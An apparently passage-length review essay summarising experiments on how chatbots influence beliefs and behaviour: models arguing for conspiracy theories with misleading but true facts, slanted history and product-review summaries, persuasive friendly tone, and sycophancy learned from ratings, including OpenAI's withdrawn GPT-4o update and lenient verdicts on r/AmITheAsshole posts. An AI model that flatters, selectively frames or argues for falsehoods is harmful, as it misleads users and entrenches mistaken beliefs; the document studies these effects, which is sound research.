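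A change of opinion may still lead to action. The correlations compare versions of the chatbot, not individual people, so they cannot show whether someone persuaded to support a petition was more likely to sign it. A moderate correlation would also have been easy to miss with only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other. It is safer to conclude only that a chatbot's effect on opinions poorly predicts its effect on behaviour.

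In an exploratory analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues found that opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the increase in signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. If personal advice works the same way, a chatbot might get a tenant who is already angry about unpaid rent to confront a flatmate that evening, without being able to convince a reluctant tenant to do so.

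### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Factual claims persuade people, but many of the claims in these conversations were false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether it is easier for a model to argue for something true. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. Nearly all of the theories were false. The researchers used no control group because earlier experiments had found almost no change in belief among people who discussed an unrelated subject.

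| Model | Change in belief when the model argued for the theory | Change in belief when it argued against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The true side had no consistent advantage unless the researchers told GPT-4o to be accurate. Removing GPT-4o's safeguards made little difference because the standard version was just as willing to promote a conspiracy theory. But when the researchers told GPT-5.2 to promote a theory, it usually argued against the theory instead, and belief in it fell by 14.0 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

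One reason for the lack of an advantage may be that people cannot easily tell true claims from false ones during a conversation. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that the persuader had made things up. People would probably find it just as hard to notice the error if a chatbot confidently repeated a mistaken Reddit comment.

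Telling GPT-4o to be accurate made it about two thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, but not clearly less effective at arguing against them. This was partly because the model did not argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations, and sometimes began to argue against it while setting out the facts. When it did promote the theory, its persuasive effect was 64% of the standard version's.

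The remaining effect came largely from true but misleading statements. For example, a model could support the idea that the moon landing was faked by correctly pointing out that governments have lied about secret projects. Checking each sentence would not expose this kind of argument, because the problem is which facts the model includes and leaves out.

True arguments did better on other measures. With GPT-4o without safeguards, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. A second conversation that corrected the model's false claims brought belief below its starting level. However, that correction came immediately, and most people misled by a chatbot will never receive one.

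Costello and colleagues also asked some participants to write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation. The proportion who would have shared a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after they heard the case against it, and rose by less than 9 points after they heard the case for it from Claude, Gemini or Grok. With GPT-5.2, which usually argued against the theory whatever its instructions, the proportion fell by 20.8 points. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, so a chatbot could mislead its users without them passing the mistake on to others.

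### Why conversations persuade

The best-supported explanation for chatbots' persuasiveness is that they provide a lot of relevant information, but none of these experiments changed the number of claims alone. Researchers randomly assigned some models instructions to use facts. These instructions made the models more persuasive, but may also have changed the tone and structure of their replies. Limiting chatbots to human speed and length cut the number of claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, but it also changed the length of the replies and the waiting time.

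Even if the number of claims is what matters, there could be several reasons. Each claim might persuade people a little more, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. People may also take a large number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without examining any of them.

The claims could have come from news articles, encyclopedias or forum posts, or the model could have made them up. The experiments do not show which, because none compared models trained with and without forum text. Such a test may be feasible. Hackenburg and colleagues gave conversational training to a model with only half a billion parameters and measured how well it persuaded people. Researchers could do the same with the two sets of models that Magnusson and colleagues trained with and without Reddit, which have up to one billion parameters. But small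 models are weak persuaders, so the experiment would need a great many participants to detect a difference.

Chatbots may also persuade people by answering their objections immediately, whereas an article may never address a particular reader's doubts. Conversations persuaded people more than a 200-word message did, which fits this explanation, but the conversations also contained more text. A cleaner test would have one group talk to a chatbot and another read transcripts of those conversations. Both groups would see the same arguments, but only the first would get answers to its own objections.

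People may also argue less with a machine than with a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. A model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. Many people in earlier pilot studies had described an AI's position as fixed, which would make arguing with it pointless.

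This is the only one of the three explanations that researchers have tested by changing a single thing, what participants believed about their partner. The experiment shows that the label can affect persuasion. It is less certain that the effect came from people arguing back less, because the researchers did not separately control how much people argued. If the finding extends to advice, the tenant might dispute a stranger's comment on Reddit but accept the same suggestion from a chatbot.

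Experiments on conspiracy theories do not show the same advantage for the AI label. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that a model could reduce belief even when participants thought it was human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) concluded that its chatbot succeeded despite being recognised as an AI, not because of it. The subject may explain the difference. People have little at stake in deciding when to exercise and may drop the argument once it seems pointless, whereas someone who suspects a cover-up may distrust a company's chatbot more than they would distrust another person.

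*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people were less persuaded by a model when they saw it as politically biased. They also became less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again.

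## Experiments with chatbots not told to persuade: framing, emphasis and tone

Most people who ask a chatbot about a historical strike or a new kettle are not looking for a debate, and nobody has told the chatbot to take a side, so any slant in the reply comes from the model's ordinary output. Experiments on such replies are the most relevant to the concern that training chatbots on forum data affects what users believe and do.

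### Summaries of two historical events

In March 2026 the psychology site PsyPost reported that chatbots' accounts of history can shift readers' politics (Dolan's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (2026)). The report was based on an experiment by Shu, Karell and colleagues, *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (2026). The 1,912 participants, chosen to resemble the US population, read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and a series of student protests in 1968 by the Third World Liberation Front, which wanted universities to teach the history and culture of ethnic minorities.

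The researchers randomly assigned each person to read either Wikipedia's summaries or one of three versions by GPT-4o. For the default version, they told the model to act as a historian and teacher. For the other two, they gave it opinions taken from survey data, so that it would write from a liberal or a conservative point of view. All the AI summaries were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions about related present-day issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

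| Summaries | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, prompted to be liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, prompted to be conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

Only the default row covers a chatbot's ordinary output. That output would move a person from the middle of a group of 100 about six places towards the liberal end. The liberal version had twice the effect.

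The default result is also the less secure of the two. When Shu and colleagues analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the liberal version had a significant effect on all three groups, but the default version had no significant effect on any. The groups could have been too small to show one, since an even split would leave only about 160 people for each combination of text and ideology. But a further analysis found moderate evidence that the default version had no effect within the groups. The conservative version had a clear effect only on conservatives.

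The researchers chose events that few people know about. Karell called the effects modest and told Dolan that he was a little surprised to find any. He said summaries of the September 11 attacks would probably have had no effect, because people already hold firm views about them. In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, he says that querying a chatbot for historical facts can influence opinions. But the participants read prepared text instead of querying a chatbot, whereas a real user picks the question and can ask for the other side.

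A stronger slant can also influence people in conversation. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), people who talked to a model with a partisan bias tended to adopt its opinions, even when the bias ran against their own party. But the researchers chose that bias, so the result is more comparable to those from the prompted summaries than to the one from the default summary.

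### Where the slant might come from

Shu and colleagues call the default slant a "latent bias", meaning one that a model acquires in training and shows without being prompted to. They also found liberal framing in GPT-4o's summaries of many similar events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots, so the choice of two left-wing causes cannot fully explain the slant. The instruction to act as a historian cannot fully explain it either, because the slant also appeared when they left that instruction out.

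They did not test which part of training produced the latent bias. They note that bias can enter at several stages and leave the effects of different training data and post-training methods to future work. Dolan says software often absorbs latent bias from the opinions on millions of web pages. That is plausible and fits the correlations Ceron and colleagues found between open models and their training data, but this experiment cannot separate the effect of web text, let alone Reddit, from that of later training.

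The comparison is also hard to interpret because Wikipedia is itself user-generated content. The experiment compares text that volunteers wrote with text from a model trained on a great deal of other people's writing. A better test of the training data's effect could use the copies of Qwen3-8B that other researchers trained on Wikipedia or Grokipedia. Each copy could summarise the Seattle strike, and researchers could then check whether readers' opinions differed depending on which summary they read.

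### How two accurate summaries can disagree

A summary can slant a discussion without containing a false sentence. As an illustration, here is an invented thread in which five people advise the tenant whose flatmate owes two months' rent:

1. "I gave mine a written deadline and had the money within a week."
2. "Put a date in writing. I just waited, and after six months he still hadn't paid."
3. "I told mine to his face that he owed me. He paid up, but we haven't spoken since."
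4. "Ask what's going on first. Mine had lost his job and was too ashamed to say. He'd paid it all back by summer."
5. "Don't push him. I did, and mine moved out and left me with the whole rent."

The first two comments favour firmness and the last two favour patience, while the third gives a reason for each. One accurate summary would be:

> One commenter set a written deadline and had the money within a week. Another raised the debt directly and also got paid. A third waited and still had nothing after six months.

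Another would be:

> One commenter confronted a flatmate and has not spoken to him since. Another pushed for payment, and the flatmate moved out, leaving the commenter to pay the whole rent. A third asked what was wrong, learned that the flatmate had lost his job, and got all the money back by summer.

A tenant who reads the first summary will probably set a deadline, and one who reads the second will probably ask a gentle question. Most of the difference comes from selection, since each summary leaves out two comments. The third comment appears in both, but the first summary keeps the payment and the second keeps the silence that followed. The rest of the difference comes from wording, as "raised the debt directly" and "confronted" describe the same conversation.

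Including all five comments would help, but the writer would still have to choose which to put first and whether to give a comment with 900 upvotes more space than one with 12. Such emphasis can affect readers. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found that summaries stressing either the benefits or the harms of something shifted people's attitudes to it.

### Summaries of product reviews

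Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), computer scientists at the University of California San Diego, studied a similar problem in shopping. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, they measured how often models change the tone of a text when summarising it, then tested whether the change affects what people would buy.

They used GPT-4o-mini as the judge of tone. It labelled each original text and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers calculated:

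framing change = summaries whose label differs from the original's ÷ all summaries

The average across six models was 26.42%. The UC San Diego press release *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* presents this as the share of reviews whose sentiment changed, but the average also includes summaries of news interviews, where changes were more common for most models. For Amazon reviews alone, the average was about 22%.

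Some of those changes may be labelling errors. Alessa and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini by having it guess the star ratings of 500 Amazon reviews. With the stars grouped into the same three labels, it was right 92% of the time. If it also mislabelled 8% of originals and, independently, 8% of summaries, up to 15% of the pairs could differ by mistake. Three of the models had a framing change of only 14.5% to 16% on reviews. The true error is probably smaller, because when a reviewer writes warmly but gives three stars, GPT-4o-mini would mislabel the review and its summary in the same way. The three labels are also crude, and might not distinguish the two summaries of the rent thread, which recommend opposite things in much the same tone.

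ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* describes a typical case. A reviewer praises a Samsung tablet's apps, then complains about its storage, connection and battery, and finally returns it. The model's summary turns this into a list of minor drawbacks to weigh against the tablet's strengths. The models also tended to follow a text's opening more closely than its middle, which favours a product when the reviewer begins with praise.

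In the test of buying decisions, 70 people considered products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. They said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a model's summary, compared with 52% after reading the original review. They would also pay 4.5% more for it. The press release and the paper's abstract say that people were "32% more likely" to buy, but 32 is the gap in percentage points. The relative increase is about 62%.

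The gap is large because Alessa and colleagues used only cases in which a model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive summary. This is a sensible way to test whether such a change matters when it happens, but it does not estimate the effect of an ordinary summary.

These cases were rare. In an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), each of the four models turned a neutral or negative Amazon review into a positive summary about 4% of the time. If such a change raises purchases by 32 points and the other summaries have no effect, summaries would raise purchases by about 1.3 points overall (0.04 × 32). Even that may be too high, because the most common change was from positive to neutral, which occurred in 6% to 7% of summaries by three of the models and 21% of those by the fourth. These figures suggest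 that the models tone down strong opinions in either direction more often than they lean positive, although ScienceBlog writes that they tend to lean positive.

A peer reviewer objected that every summary involves choices about emphasis, and that people might change the tone just as often as models do. Alessa and colleagues agreed that their study cannot settle this. They replied that companies use models where human summaries would be impractical, so what matters is whether the models' changes are acceptable. That is fair as advice to a company, but shoppers would need a comparison with human summaries to know whether chatbots distort reviews more than a magazine does. The models tested were also small or old even in 2025, and included GPT-3.5. None of the 18 remedies the researchers tried worked for every model and task.

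Shopping sites usually summarise many reviews at once, which is more like summarising a forum thread. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that Amazon's AI summaries give too much weight to fake reviews. The summaries are based on themes that many reviews share, and fake reviews resemble one another more than real ones do. If forum summaries work the same way, a company that plants 20 similar comments could gain more from the summary than from the thread, where a reader might notice the repetition.

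### A friendlier tone

A chatbot can also influence people through its manner. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested this with 477 people who believed they were trying out a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared set and received false information. The assistant was highly conversational for some people and much less so for others. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, Penn State news article).

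People found the information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgments or detect emotions. If they are right, a conversational tone makes people overlook a reason to doubt the assistant, even though the tone is not evidence that the information is true.

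The researchers also varied whether people were warned about errors or could check the answer. One group saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Two groups had a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer, which one group had to click and the other could ignore. A fourth group had neither icon nor button. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, not among those who saw the icon. Nearly half of those who could choose clicked it.

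People who chose to click the button may already have been more sceptical, so the compulsory button is the better test of the effect of checking. But a compulsory check would be tiresome in daily use, and the people most misled by a friendly tone may be the least likely to use an optional one. Because the assistant was always wrong, the experiment also cannot show whether checking helps people tell true answers from false ones, or whether a friendly tone makes them more likely to accept good advice.

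Yazan (2026) reports an experiment in which people could use both a chatbot and web search. A warm style made them more likely to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots, and hardly on the answer itself.

So when a chatbot first tells the tenant that their frustration is understandable, it may both comfort them and make the advice that follows more believable, even if that advice came from a single mistaken comment on Reddit.

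### Repeated use and the lack of a neutral text

These experiments measured people's reactions to one brief exposure, usually within minutes. Karell suggests that small effects could build up over many uses, but his team did not test this, and the effects could also fade. If the 0.10-point shift from the default history summaries faded as fast as the effects of persuasive conversations with GPT-4o in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, about 0.04 points would remain after a month. In an eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, an assistant that quietly argued one side on basic income had almost no effect, which is a reason to doubt that the effects of brief exposures quickly add up. But basic income came up rarely in those conversations, whereas a general slant could appear in answers on hundreds of subjects.

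A harder problem is choosing what to compare a chatbot with. In the history experiment, GPT-4o's summaries left readers more liberal than Wikipedia's did. The researchers had no text that everyone would accept as neutral, so the experiment cannot show whether GPT-4o leaned left or Wikipedia leaned right. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tests whether the wording of a question changes a model's political stance. It takes its baseline from political survey questions and calls them only the "closest available approximation" to neutral ones.

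Kaeberlein and Alikhani (2025) found in *How LLMs Influence Perceived Bias in Journalism* that when the subject is human rights, AI's measured tone can play down the people most affected and make misinformation more convincing. A developer who trained a chatbot to sound neutral might therefore make any slant harder to notice without removing it.

One way round the problem is to compare a chatbot's influence with that of a process people already consider fair. *DeliberationBench* (2026) takes its policy proposals from Deliberative Polls, in which members of the public discuss an issue in depth before giving their opinions. Its researchers asked people to discuss the same proposals with a chatbot for two to ten messages. They included a control condition, partly because half of the 12 topics concerned how people interact with chatbots, and any conversation with one could teach participants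 something about that.

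## Experiments on sycophancy: what agreement does to users

A chatbot can also influence people by agreeing with them. A sycophantic model agrees with, flatters or validates its user beyond what the facts or other people's judgment support. The slant then comes from the user's own views, so two people on opposite sides of a quarrel can each believe the chatbot agreed with them.

### How ratings can teach a model to agree

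Suppose a tenant writes that a flatmate who owes rent is obviously lying about being short of money. One draft answer agrees, and another points out that the tenant has no evidence. If raters tend to choose the agreeable answer, the preference model will score agreement higher, and training on those scores will make the assistant more likely to agree.

In earlier work summarised in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three collections of ratings. The preferred answers were more emotionally validating and less direct than the rejected ones, but no more likely to accept the user's version of events.

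Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how training turns such a taste into behaviour. In the simplest case, where all agreeing answers get one score and all correcting answers get another, their result reduces to:

new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(training strength × score advantage of agreeing)

If a model agrees with a mistaken user 30% of the time and agreement scores one point higher than correction, training at a strength of 1 raises the rate to 54%, and a strength of 2 raises it to 76%. Real scores vary, and a few agreeable answers with very high scores can make training increase agreement even if corrections score better on average. Under the formula, this kind of training amplifies agreement but doesn't create it, because a model that never agreed with the mistaken user would start with odds of zero and stay there. Shapira and colleagues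 propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the score, just large enough to stop the rate from rising.

### ChatGPT's withdrawn update

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that the update validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

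OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. The thumbs signal probably contributed, but OpenAI has not published an experiment that separates its effect from those of the other changes.

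Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy, and users in a small trial liked the new version. The company released it partly because of their approval, the same kind of signal that had probably helped cause the problem. These ratings came from ChatGPT users, not forum voters.

### Model verdicts on r/AmITheAsshole

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole to 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

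In one of the examples, which The Decoder describes, someone asked whether it was wrong to leave rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top reply on Reddit was that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o answered "No" and called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

According to the study's 2025 preprint, the researchers got the 51% by treating the top comment as the forum's verdict and telling each model to output only "YTA" (you're the asshole) or "NTA" (not the asshole). The figure therefore measures a forced choice, not the advice a user would normally get. Because the researchers chose only posts with a guilty verdict, a model could err only by being too lenient, and one that answered at random would have found about half of the posters not at fault. *ELEPHANT* also includes a sharper test, in which a model is given the same quarrel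 from each side. A model that finds neither narrator at fault is siding with whoever asks. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that changing a post's pronouns or tone can also reverse a verdict.

Poor judgment alone is a less convincing explanation for the results on two other datasets. On 3,027 requests for advice, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned far more often than human advisers did. On 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time. Both rates exclude replies that did not clearly take a side, which made up more than two thirds of a typical model's replies.

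The paper's headline figure is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This seems to be a gap in percentage points, because it matches the average of the figures for the three datasets (48, 51 and 47), and a relative increase over the forum's rate of zero would be undefined.

Forum votes may be a poor standard of right and wrong. The voters choose to be there, they hear only one side, and a single top comment stands for all of them. Cheng and colleagues accept that the verdicts may reflect the norms of one community, but they report similar results when they used the judgments of paid online workers instead. Hearing one side also makes a guilty verdict more credible, because posters usually tell the version of a story that is kindest to them, and strangers who blame them anyway probably have a reason. Still, a vote cannot settle a moral question, and the models may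 have been right in some of the 51% of cases where they departed from the forum.

### Whether the agreement comes from forums

If the models had simply imitated r/AmITheAsshole, they would have repeated its guilty verdicts. The posts are public, so some models may have seen these threads, verdicts included, during pretraining. The models' leniency therefore points more to post-training than to imitation of Reddit, though it doesn't rule out imitation. If the forum clears most posters, a model that had learned only the usual verdict would clear many of the guilty ones too. A model might also have learned leniency from other subreddits where people go for sympathy and voters reward those who give it.

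Open models allow a more direct test, because researchers can examine them after each stage of training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, gave three small open models three tests of sycophancy. On the *ELEPHANT* test, which includes posts from r/AmITheAsshole, the models scored between 41% and 53% after pretraining, and between 75% and 84% after training on example answers. Training on ratings then changed the scores by 4 points or less. Across all three tests, training on ratings raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

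On personal advice, much of the agreeableness appeared after pretraining, the stage in which models read most of their forum text, but before training on ratings, which people usually blame. Ratings may still be indirectly responsible, because larger commercial models that had trained on ratings wrote many of the example answers. One part of the *ELEPHANT* score, the tendency to accept a user's premise without challenging it, was already high after pretraining. That tendency could come from forum posts or from any other text in which people answer a question as asked.

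Yang and colleagues also looked for a pattern of activity inside each model that accompanied sycophantic answers, and measured how strongly different training data produced it. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset of Reddit comments produced it less strongly than either the example answers or the ratings the developers used. The researchers call this check preliminary, and they derived the pattern from multiple-choice questions about opinions. Still, it is the most direct evidence available on forum votes, and it suggests that they encourage sycophancy less than the usual training data does.

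Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 open models through 741 saved versions. They showed each model a short moral story, an assistant's verdict they had written, and a user's objection, then checked whether the model changed the verdict. Most of the models already gave way before post-training, which made some more likely to do so and others less. Post-training mainly determined which questions a model gave way on. One version of Olmo 3 gave way much more often when its developers introduced midtraining data that contained instructions. The multiple-choice questions rewritten from Reddit are a small part of the same stage, but Huang and Cai did not test them separately.

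*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) traces deference to a claim in the user's question to pretraining, but attributes giving up an answer under pushback to post-training. Its finding on pushback may differ from Huang and Cai's because their models had to defend a verdict that the researchers had written for them. None of these studies retrained a model without forum text, so they can show when sycophancy appears but not whether Reddit contributed to it.

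### What agreement does to people in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from r/AmITheAsshole in which the forum had blamed the poster and GPT-4o had not. They then read a reply that either took the poster's side or agreed with the forum. In the third, people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot instructed either to justify or to condemn their behaviour.

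The table shows how people who received agreement differed from those who received disagreement, on scales from 1 to 7. Repair means apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour.

| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
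| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, where people knew more about the situation than the chatbot did. In an exploratory analysis of participants' messages to the other person in the conflict, 50% of participants the chatbot had agreed with apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those it had disagreed with.

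Participants nevertheless preferred the agreeable replies, rating them 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusting them more, and being more willing to return to the same adviser. A warmer tone did not change how far the replies moved people's judgment of the dispute. Neither did labeling the adviser as human or AI, although people said they trusted a supposed human more. In the live chats, the agreeable chatbot suggested considering the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its replies, which may partly explain why its users were less willing to make amends.

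The main weakness of the live experiment is that no group received a neutral reply or no reply at all. The disagreeing chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Without a neutral group, it is impossible to tell whether approval made people surer of themselves or condemnation made them less sure. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. It is also unclear who was better off, because nobody had established who was at fault, and some of the people whom the critical chatbot made readier to apologise may have done nothing wrong.

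### Agreement compared with no chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included the missing control group, people who decided without a chatbot. The researchers gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger and whether to support a policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided with no chatbot, an ordinary one, or one instructed to be more sycophantic.

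The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet it brought the views of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with the group that had no chatbot. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the chatbot to move people's views further apart. The more sycophantic version brought views together less, but it did not leave them significantly further apart than in the group without a chatbot.

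Conlon and Schwardmann think the information in the replies outweighed the slant. On questions with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, and choices converged more when it stated more facts and gave a larger share of opposing arguments. This is good evidence that a sycophantic adviser can be better than none. But the finding may not apply to a quarrel between flatmates, because the chatbot's only information about what happened is the user's account.

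Their participants also found the extra sycophancy less useful and less enjoyable, whereas those in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred agreement. The findings are compatible because the first study tested the more sycophantic chatbot against an ordinary, mildly flattering one, while Cheng and colleagues tested an agreeable chatbot against one that told people they were wrong. People may want some support but distrust a chatbot that overdoes it.

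Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and raised their opinion of their own intelligence and empathy. But Conlon and Schwardmann point out that standard models had no effect on attitudes in these experiments. The changes came from models explicitly instructed to be sycophantic, so they show what could happen if a company made its chatbot more agreeable.

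An ordinary chatbot misled people in a puzzle from Batista and Griffiths's *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026). The 557 participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. Many people first guess a narrower rule, such as "increases by two". In each round, participants told a chatbot their guess and received another example. If the chatbot offers 8, 10, 12, the example fits both rules, so the person feels confirmed without learning which one is right.

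In an experiment where people tried to work out a rule from examples, only 5.9% of those using GPT-5.1 with no special instructions on which examples to give found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who received random sets of even numbers. Confidence rose by 5 points out of 100 in the first group and fell by 57 in the second. More people dropped out of the random group, which makes the comparison somewhat less reliable. People using a version told to praise them did no worse than those using the default, with 11.8% finding the rule, so the default's examples probably did more harm than compliments would have. Search engines have a similar problem, called the narrow search effect.

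### How much agreement is worth as evidence

A person can reason correctly and still be misled by an agreeable chatbot. Suppose the tenant is 60% sure that the flatmate can afford the rent and asks a chatbot, which agrees. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives:

new odds = old odds × (chance of agreement if the user is right ÷ chance of agreement if the user is wrong)

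A tenant who is 60% sure of being right puts the odds at 1.5 to 1. If the tenant assumes the chatbot is three times as likely to agree when the tenant is right as when the tenant is wrong, one agreement raises the odds to 4.5 to 1, or about 82%. A second agreement raises them to 13.5 to 1, or about 93%. But if the chatbot always agrees, the true ratio is 1, and the tenant should still be 60% sure after any number of agreements. The tenant's only mistake is the assumed ratio of three.

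Most chatbots disagree sometimes. If one agrees with 90% of users who are right and 80% of those who are wrong, its agreement should raise the tenant's confidence only from 60% to 63%. Its disagreement should lower that confidence from 60% to 43%, because it disagrees twice as often with users who are wrong, so its objections deserve much more attention than its support.

Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that when a chatbot draws its examples from the user's own theory and the user takes them for independent evidence, the user grows more confident in their first guess. The average belief across all users stays the same, so an experiment that measured only average opinion could miss the effect.

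Prompted by reports that chatbots had reinforced users' delusions, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated longer conversations in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. Their simulated user starts undecided between a true and a false claim, states an opinion in each of 100 rounds, and updates perfectly on the replies. In some rounds the chatbot picks a reply at random from the true evidence, and in others it gives whichever reply best supports the opinion just stated, even if it has to invent one. When the chatbot never flatters, users almost never become 99% sure of the false claim. When it always flatters, half of them do, because its replies reinforce whichever opinion they state early on.

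Restricting the chatbot to true facts made false certainty less common but did not eliminate it, since the chatbot could still choose which facts to mention. Warning users about sycophancy also helped, but only partly. A warned user soon noticed a chatbot that flattered constantly, but found a moderately sycophantic one harder to detect, especially if it stated only true facts.

These results describe an idealised user who hears from nobody else for 100 rounds. Real people can ask a friend, and they may learn to discount a chatbot's support. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than less frequent users did, which fits the idea that experience helps people allow for flattery. But nobody was assigned to use AI more often, so frequent users may differ from the others in many other ways.

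### Newer models and how to measure them

Cheng and colleagues tested their 11 models between March and August 2025, so the 51% may not apply to current chatbots. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no sign that sycophancy was increasing over time. The average model was about as sycophantic as their ordinary chatbot, and far less so than the version they had told to flatter. But they measured only the first reply, and a model might give in later when the user objects.

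Sycophancy is also difficult to separate from kindness. *FIGS* (2026) criticises the *ELEPHANT* test for counting warmth as sycophancy, even when a reply comforts someone and still tells them they were wrong. Its researchers wrote deliberately cold replies, which passed the *ELEPHANT* test, but most of them failed a separate check for giving users an appropriate amount of validation. The high scores that Yang and colleagues found after training on example answers may therefore partly reflect models learning to be polite. Training a chatbot to do well on such a test might make it colder without making it more willing to disagree.

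## Direct comparisons of chat and search

Most of the experiments described so far tested only a chatbot or only a search engine. Comparing their results is risky because the participants, topics and measures all differed. For example, a 9-point rise in agreement after a debate with a chatbot is not directly comparable to a 37% rise in a candidate's votes after a biased search. A fairer test randomly assigns people to one tool or the other, gives both groups the same task and asks them the same questions afterwards. Even then, chat and search differ in several ways, any of which could explain a difference in what people believe or choose.

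### Choosing a book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to pick one to receive, out of a catalogue of 5,495. Their software secretly marked as sponsored a random fifth of the books it showed each person, so someone unaffected by the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

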